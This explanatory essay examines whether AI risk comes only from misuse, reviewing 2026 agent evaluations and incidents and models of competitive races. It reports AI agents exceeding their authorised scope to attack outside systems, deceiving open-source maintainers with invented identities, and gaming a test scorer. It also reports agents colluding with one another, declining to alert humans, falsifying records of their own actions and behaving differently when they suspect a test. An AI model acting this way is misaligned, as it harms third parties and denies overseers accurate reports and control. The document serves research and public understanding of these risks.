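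GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs, although nobody had requested one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The simulated victims were open-source developers, who publish their code for anyone to use and had nothing to do with the challenge. Astra invented false identities to deceive them and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified a problem.

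Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Asking for permission is usually a good sign in an agent, but it gives little protection if the agent treats almost any reply as approval.

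In the earlier round, whose results OpenAI published when it launched Astra, explicitly prohibiting internet use removed about 97% of the attacks. Gooding reports that attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the agent could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it. These rates come from a separate report and may not be comparable with the 29.2%.

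A defender of the misuse-only claim could fairly conclude that poor communication by the people who set the test caused most of the problem. But people often give incomplete instructions and rely on whoever receives them to know what goes without saying. Someone who hires a locksmith to test the office locks does not expect to have to tell him not to rob the lock factory. Even a 0.4% attack rate matters for software that runs very often. A company that ran such an agent 1,000 times would expect about four attacks at that rate, though ordinary work would probably give the agent much less reason to attack anyone than AISI's challenges did.

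### Evidence that newer models behave better

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. According to Gooding, the company said GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one evaluation, compared with 0% for Astra. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal tasks, monitors flagged more serious misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. These cases included using a credential to read staff messages and altering a script to get past a safeguard.

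Apollo Research, an independent testing group, also found an improvement. In one of its simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that false data could do, Astra did not falsify any in 20,000 runs.

Astra did better than Sol in several tests but worse in AISI's. This can happen when a model learns to respect limits in situations like those in its training but still ignores them in unfamiliar ones, as the shield-collecting system did on a small scale. Astra was also more capable than Sol, and a model that can't complete a supply-chain attack will score well on a test that counts completed attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

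### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its results, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation. In internal tests, the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and it sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

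Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. This is the problem of the stand-in again. An agent can treat both a broken link and a refused password as obstacles to finishing the job, so training that rewards persistence with one may encourage persistence with the other.

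OpenAI published no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra with its announcement, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the behaviour was. But the company gave up a planned launch despite strong commercial reasons to go ahead, which suggests that it took the results seriously. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it planned to look for the cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. That may work, but a developer can only reward behaviour it can observe, and one of the model's faults was that it misreported its own actions.

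OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report, mentions stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance and additional checks before users get wider access. These measures protect against malicious customers but don't necessarily keep the model within its scope when the customer is honest.

### Whether the tests are contrived

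Sceptics object that researchers get alarming results because they write scenarios that invite them. A test that leaves blackmail as the only way to succeed will produce some blackmail, and a test with an impossible challenge and an apparently open internet connection will produce some attacks. The sceptics are right that these tests don't measure how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The 96% in Anthropic's study is not the chance that an office assistant will blackmail its boss. Crash tests don't measure how often cars crash either, but engineers run them to learn what happens when a car does. Tests of agents are useful for the same reason, because an agent in wide use will eventually meet some situations that no one planned for.

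A more difficult problem is that models may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results on Astra, which frequently noticed signs that its surroundings might be simulated. If Astra attacked only because it had concluded that no real person could be hurt, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The statements may not reveal what caused the behaviour, but the difference is a reason to doubt that tests always exaggerate the danger. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how much reasoning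 it did. Apollo therefore did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

Researchers are trying to reduce both problems. AISI has built software that simulates a realistic workplace, so that an agent has fewer clues that it is being tested. For a later study of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the institute built 100 varied scenarios in which an agent might attack outsiders, so the results depend less on any one scenario.

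The best answer to the charge that such tests are contrived is evidence from outside simulations. In a July 2026 test with a live internet connection, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them against real people. The software developer Simon Willison called this "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off their safety filters. He is probably right that better precautions would have prevented these actions. But if a capable agent with an honest operator can be expected to attack strangers when nothing stops it, the danger does not depend on a malicious user.

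### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or a hot mess

Bostrom's pi-calculating system is frightening partly because it is consistent. Every action serves the same goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues asked whether the failures of actual models look like that, or whether the models are simply erratic. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the errors into two parts:

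average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its average squared error is 16. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but all of it comes from variance, because its answers average 10. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence", which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

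The researchers found that models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but they were more incoherent in several of the harder settings. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody wanted.

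This is limited evidence against the most dramatic version of Bostrom's worry. Incoherence is a share of the error, so a model can become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes. Most of the tasks, such as science questions and programming problems, had known right answers and gave the model little opportunity to acquire power. Errors that are largely variance can still include bias, and Hägele and colleagues think their results make it more important to study badly chosen rewards, which are a source of bias.

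AISI's test of Astra only partly fits either picture. The model was unpredictable from run to run, completing an attack in 29.2% of them. But in a run that ended in an attack, it could follow a coherent plan over many steps, inventing identities and building trust before it delivered the harmful code. It was also pursuing the goal it had been given, to solve the challenge, but it chose the wrong means.

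A system that makes random errors is no safer for a well-meaning user than one that consistently pursues a wrong goal, so the distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the misuse-only claim. If errors are random, an operator can run three copies of a system and go with the majority. When each copy is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting doesn't help if all three copies have learned the same wrong goal. Even with random errors, the copies have to vote before any of them acts, because outvoting a copy doesn't undo an attack it has already carried out.

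## When AI agents broke into outside computers in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The case tests the misuse-only claim better than a simulation would, because the victim was real and OpenAI has published much about what its staff wanted the agents to do. By late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK's AISI had also disclosed that models had acted against real outsiders during tests.

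### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI tested how well its newest models could attack software, to decide what protections they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of almost 900 exercises. In most of them, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that the break-in worked.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing high-risk hacking, and the models were less inclined than usual to refuse. With those safeguards on, the test would have measured the safeguards as well as the models' skill. The instructions called for advanced attacks by complex routes, but OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without direct internet access, and to attack only the program in its exercise. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned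 to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, because nobody could have exploited the flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed with each other. A human tester stuck on one of them would probably have reported that it seemed to have no solution, but the agents rarely gave up.

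### What the agents did

From 8 July, agents that were stuck found ways to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises, so most never took part. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

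In July, most people thought the agents had been trying to get the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the cybersecurity researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer compared the attack to a student breaking into the teacher's house to steal the answer key.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Days before the attack, and within hours of starting to exchange messages, agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw, which they could not do in an exercise that was impossible to solve. Platformer's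 *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* corrects its earlier account because of this finding.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had found the flags, so they could have submitted the flags they had and passed without the attack.

OpenAI still lists the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, and some agents did look for them. But it agrees that many kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because of what they had concluded about the scorer. Both groups were trying to pass a test dishonestly. Agents looking for the flag were at least pursuing what the exercise asked for, though by a forbidden route. Those that already had it were trying to look as if they had earned it, which was no use to OpenAI because it had set the exercises to find out what its models could really do.

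Some agents noted that the attack might be off limits. One wrote in its reasoning that it was "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution". Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. According to Platformer, investigators found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human to hacking, cheating or other unwanted behaviour, but none did. Agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsifications, all small.

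The disclosed damage was limited. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf later told a conference in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's Finnish news report *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI noticed on 19 July and says its customers were unaffected.

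This account depends heavily on OpenAI. The three outside investigators spent six days on its premises, worked from records it supplied, and let it remove non-public information from their report. Because there was so much to read, they delegated much of the analysis to AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This is more likely to have affected the finding about motive than the number of messages, because identifying a motive requires interpreting what the agents wrote. But OpenAI had little reason to let outsiders publish such an embarrassing story unless it was broadly true.

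### Three readings of the attack

Headlines said the agents had gone rogue, but experts disagreed about whether the word fits. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thinks it does not, and that the system simply found a way to cheat. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

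Woodward's reading gives less support than it seems to for the view that AI is a tool that does what its user wants. OpenAI had asked for an attack on a program in a test, not on another company. The agents kept to the goal only loosely and chose means that OpenAI had not asked for. Woodward also calls it "probably slightly reckless" to have let the system get so far. People are reckless when they risk a result they do not want, so his criticism implies that OpenAI did not intend the attack on the other company.

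The computer scientist Cal Newport puts more weight on carelessness. He explains that a language model only produces text, and that a separate control program, called a harness, turns its plans into actions. He argues that such systems are designed to get around restrictions and break into servers in a test like ExploitGym. He therefore attributes the incident to an unpredictable plan and a company too sloppy to contain it, rather than to a rogue agent. He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident". Later disclosures support his view that the company was careless. OpenAI says that on 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning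 signs.

Newport wrote before the METR investigation appeared, so he assumed that the system wanted the answers and did not discuss the hundreds of agents working together. His main point still holds, because an unpredictable system can do harm without malice. But it counts against the claim that AI risk comes only from misuse, since he warns that these systems may "attack systems you didn't intend to target", which can happen even if the operator means well.

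Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, accepts calling the agents rogue if the word means that they went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that they had developed malicious goals of their own. He told Scientific American that breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. His reading is the most explicit about the operator's intention and best fits the later evidence that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) calls such cases "genie behavior", apparently after the folk-tale genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

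The three men disagree about the word "rogue" and about how surprised we should be, but none of them suggests that OpenAI wanted anyone to attack Hugging Face. Nor does Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who told NPR that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that talk of a rogue AI takes some of the heat off the company. The decision was human, but it was a decision to run a test without certain safeguards, and OpenAI thought the test was sealed off from the outside world. (Whether the company's fault could turn the attack into misuse after all is a separate question.)

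### The good-intentions test

The users were OpenAI's own staff, who wanted to find out how dangerous their models were. The attack would have happened even if no AI user had meant harm that July, so it belongs under unintended risk.

The staff had asked for hacking, which can be harmful, but breaking into ExploitGym's target programs hurts nobody because they exist for AI systems to attack. Similarly, if a fire brigade burns down an empty house for practice and sparks set fire to the house next door, the firefighters did not intend the second fire, even though they started the first one deliberately.

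Treating one of the agents as the malicious user would not save the claim that all AI risk comes from misuse by users. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that organised much of the cheating by giving hundreds of assignments to other agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board. This agent might count as a user with bad intentions if a user is whoever gives an AI system its tasks. But "misuse by users" would then include AI systems misusing each other with no human wanting it, which is the danger the claim is supposed to rule out. Checking customers' identities or threatening them with prison would not stop such a user.

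OpenAI's own conclusion is that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

### Other incidents in 2026

Agents also targeted real people that month in the hacking exercise that AISI ran with a live internet connection. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

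In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several people who pressed the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm.

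AISI's staff made the break-ins more likely by not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI runs such tests to keep the public safe, and few operators would have better intentions. It concluded that harm may come from capable agents exceeding their authorised scope as well as from people who deliberately misuse models.

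After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

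Three different models reacted in different ways to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
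- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had noted that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay", but then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed the year 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the target was real, it stopped.

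Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That seems fair for a model that has reason to think everything it encounters is simulated, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after it knew this was false. Either way, the testers did not intend to harm any of the three organisations. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

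Google's case happened in May and became public in September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes a test in which Google's model Gemini had to get information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini cracked a password to enter the real company's service, and in two other runs it used login details from public repositories to enter two more companies. Google says that Gemini stopped each time after identifying the services as real, and that this was not misalignment. If so, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7. But it had already broken into three companies by mistake, so these incidents were accidents in the ordinary sense.

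Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's model also compromised an outside organisation during a test with Irregular. Meta says its model did not escape from a secure environment or carry out an advanced attack. Here too, the test affected an outsider although the testers meant no harm.

Engadget reports that all four companies, including OpenAI, had incidents because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, though the attack on Hugging Face was not one of them. Because these incidents share a cause, they provide less evidence about how often developers lose control of their models than four separate failures would. They do show that models from several developers will attack outside computers when a tester's mistake makes this possible.

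The longest list of incidents comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. The complaint mentions Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on inadequate testing and safeguards. Although he has reason to make OpenAI look bad, he accuses it of carelessness with its agents, not of sending them to attack.

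### Tests, missing safeguards and small damage

Nearly all of these incidents happened in tests of hacking ability. The testers asked for attacks, gave the agents the tools and often removed safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what Claude did, and OpenAI says its own would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Both companies have products to sell, but AISI does not, and it also saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often AI agents will attack someone during ordinary office work.

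However, agents had already begun to behave in this way on ordinary tasks. OpenAI reports that on 8 May, an agent in training could not reach the documents it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break into an internal service to get them, but failed. Five days later, an agent that needed a missing protein file used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for it. Neither agent is known to have done any harm. But many honest customers will ask agents to fill in spreadsheets and find files, and some of those tasks will be impossible too.

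The safeguards are also less reassuring than they sound, because developers have to try out new models before they know which protections the models need. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon be as capable as those in the July attack. A well-meaning user could run one of them without any safeguards.

The best reason to doubt that these incidents amount to a serious risk is that the known damage was limited. Nobody died, and the reported losses were mostly credentials, code and some data. But the actual damage may be greater, since the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed that Claude had broken in. People and systems outside the tests also helped limit the damage, such as the maintainer who rejected the harmful code. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and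 success was narrow. Hobbhahn thinks OpenAI was lucky that its agents hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

Commentators disagree about how much worse such incidents could get. According to Platformer, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that after another increase this large in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness, agents might try to hide inside an AI company's computers and stay there. But Newport told readers outside cybersecurity that they had little to worry about.

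Cotra's figure is a personal judgement about models that do not exist yet, and the July agents were still mostly trying to pass a test. But some of them stopped working on their own exercises and collected access and credentials that might help the group. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that systems with almost any goal would gather resources. Newport's reassurance depends on developers being careful, and OpenAI did tighten its security after July. According to the California complaint, an agent in a training run got out again on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person stepped in.

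## Competition between companies and between states

A company may test its AI agents too hastily because its staff are careless, or because it fears that a rival will get ahead. In the second case, more careful staff might not help much, since they would face the same rival. This is an example of structural risk, which would remain even if any one person acted differently.

### The last step before the harm

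Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people who sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm. They propose to punish the person who misused a system or repair the system that failed, and pay less attention to what made the misuse or failure likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of an avalanche, and suggest it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

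Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system in 1914 as a historical example. Armies travelled by train on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A country that waited while its neighbour mobilised might not be ready in time. On one prominent interpretation, this gave governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves a reason to hurry, which helped start and spread the First World War. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example illustrates their argument better than it proves it.

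AI could change governments' incentives in a similar way. A country with nuclear weapons deters attacks by being able to strike back after one. Suppose AI let a rival track all of that country's submarines and mobile missiles. In a crisis, the country might fire its missiles first for fear of losing them, which would be a new form of the security dilemma. The officers who fired the missiles would intend to kill, but they might not use AI, and the rival might have tracked the submarines only to protect itself. AI would then have helped cause the war without anyone misusing it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

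Incentives can also change how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision software, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found the car had detected her early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that system off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

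Nobody at Uber wanted to kill a pedestrian. Better vision software would not have saved her, but a braver engineer might have by insisting on the brake, so incentives were only part of the cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than mainly as a separate category. The Uber crash was an accident that competition made more likely. Competition can also make misuse more likely, for example when researchers who want recognition publish a model that propagandists then use. Of the risks that competition raises, only the unintended ones count against the claim that misuse accounts for all AI risk.

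### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of the *n* teams has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

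Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and µ. Capability usually decides the race when µ is large, but if µ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable one by taking fewer precautions.

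Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. However, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it does win, its system is now slightly more dangerous. That costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when:

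*s* = µ / (*en*)

If µ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, all their formulas together give these risks of disaster:

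| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. For example, when the importance of skill (µ) is 5 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

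The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the lead limits how safe the leading team can be. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so with *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% risk of disaster.

The model is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts. It has a single race with a single winner, precautions always slow a team down, and no customer or government steps in. But it shows that a race can be very dangerous even if nobody is careless or wants a disaster. The teams understand the risk exactly and accept it because they fear losing.

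### Two companies that both mean well

To see the trap in a smaller example, suppose two companies sell competing AI agents, and each must decide whether to test its next model fully or cut testing short to release it sooner. The invented profits are in millions of dollars a year, after subtracting each company's own expected losses from accidents.

| | Company A's profit | Company B's profit | Yearly risk of a serious accident |
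|---|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | 49 | 49 | 1% |
| Only A cuts testing | 75 | 15 | 5% |
| Only B cuts testing | 15 | 75 | 5% |
| Both cut testing | 40 | 40 | 10% |

If B tests fully, A earns 75 by cutting and 49 by testing. If B cuts, A earns 40 by cutting and 15 by testing. So A earns more by cutting whether B tests or cuts, and the same is true for B. But if both cut, each earns 40 instead of the 49 it would have earned if both had tested, and the risk of an accident is ten times as high. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident rises from about 10% to about 65%.

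Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company wants an accident, and removing every malicious customer would not change the choice they face. If A's chief executive refuses to cut testing anyway, the yearly risk falls from 10% to 5%. But her company earns 15 while its rival earns 75, so her investors may replace her with someone less scrupulous.

A simple agreement to test fully would not solve the problem, because either company could still gain 26 by secretly breaking it. An agreement might hold if the companies could check each other's testing and expected to compete for many years. A company that cheated would gain 26 in the first year, but if its rival then cut testing too, it would lose 9 in each later year and be worse off overall after three such years. The threat of this loss would do little to deter a company that expects its next model to win the market permanently.

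A government could instead fine companies that cut testing. If it always caught them, any fine above 26 would make full testing the better choice whatever the other company did. If it caught them only half the time, the fine would have to be above 52.

Governments can also hinder cooperation on safety through antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that companies may avoid working together on safety for fear of breaking this law. They might hesitate even to test models jointly or share information about dangers, which he thinks could reduce catastrophic risks.

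### What the companies did in 2026

Some of the best evidence that AI companies feel this pressure comes from Anthropic. In September 2023 the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a weaker one.

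Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

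Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to wait if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, so Anthropic's position resembles that of the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes precautions only as far as its lead allows. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still includes an appendix of commitments about competitors.

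Competition may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a prediction. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. A company that wants to drop a burdensome promise also has a motive to blame its rivals, though the promise would have been less burdensome if those rivals had been bound by it too.

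Competition doesn't always make companies less careful, because competitors can also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. However, it is easier to copy a policy than to stop work when the policy requires it.

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace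 of automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the dilemma in the table. The signatories can describe the pressure well because they work under it. They also have a stake in the outcome, since a slowdown that bound everyone could protect the companies already in the lead. Still, it is striking that so many people asked for limits on their own work.

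Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks coordination is unnecessary. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Zuckerberg replied that every company has the incentive and the ability to work at a safe pace on its own, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had delayed the release of its AI agent, Muse, for several months to make it safer, without asking its rivals to wait.

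Meta's delay and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence against the idea that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios reports that OpenAI also paused training, but only after the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to. These examples show that the pressure to hurry has limits, though waiting a few months is easier than giving up a lead permanently.

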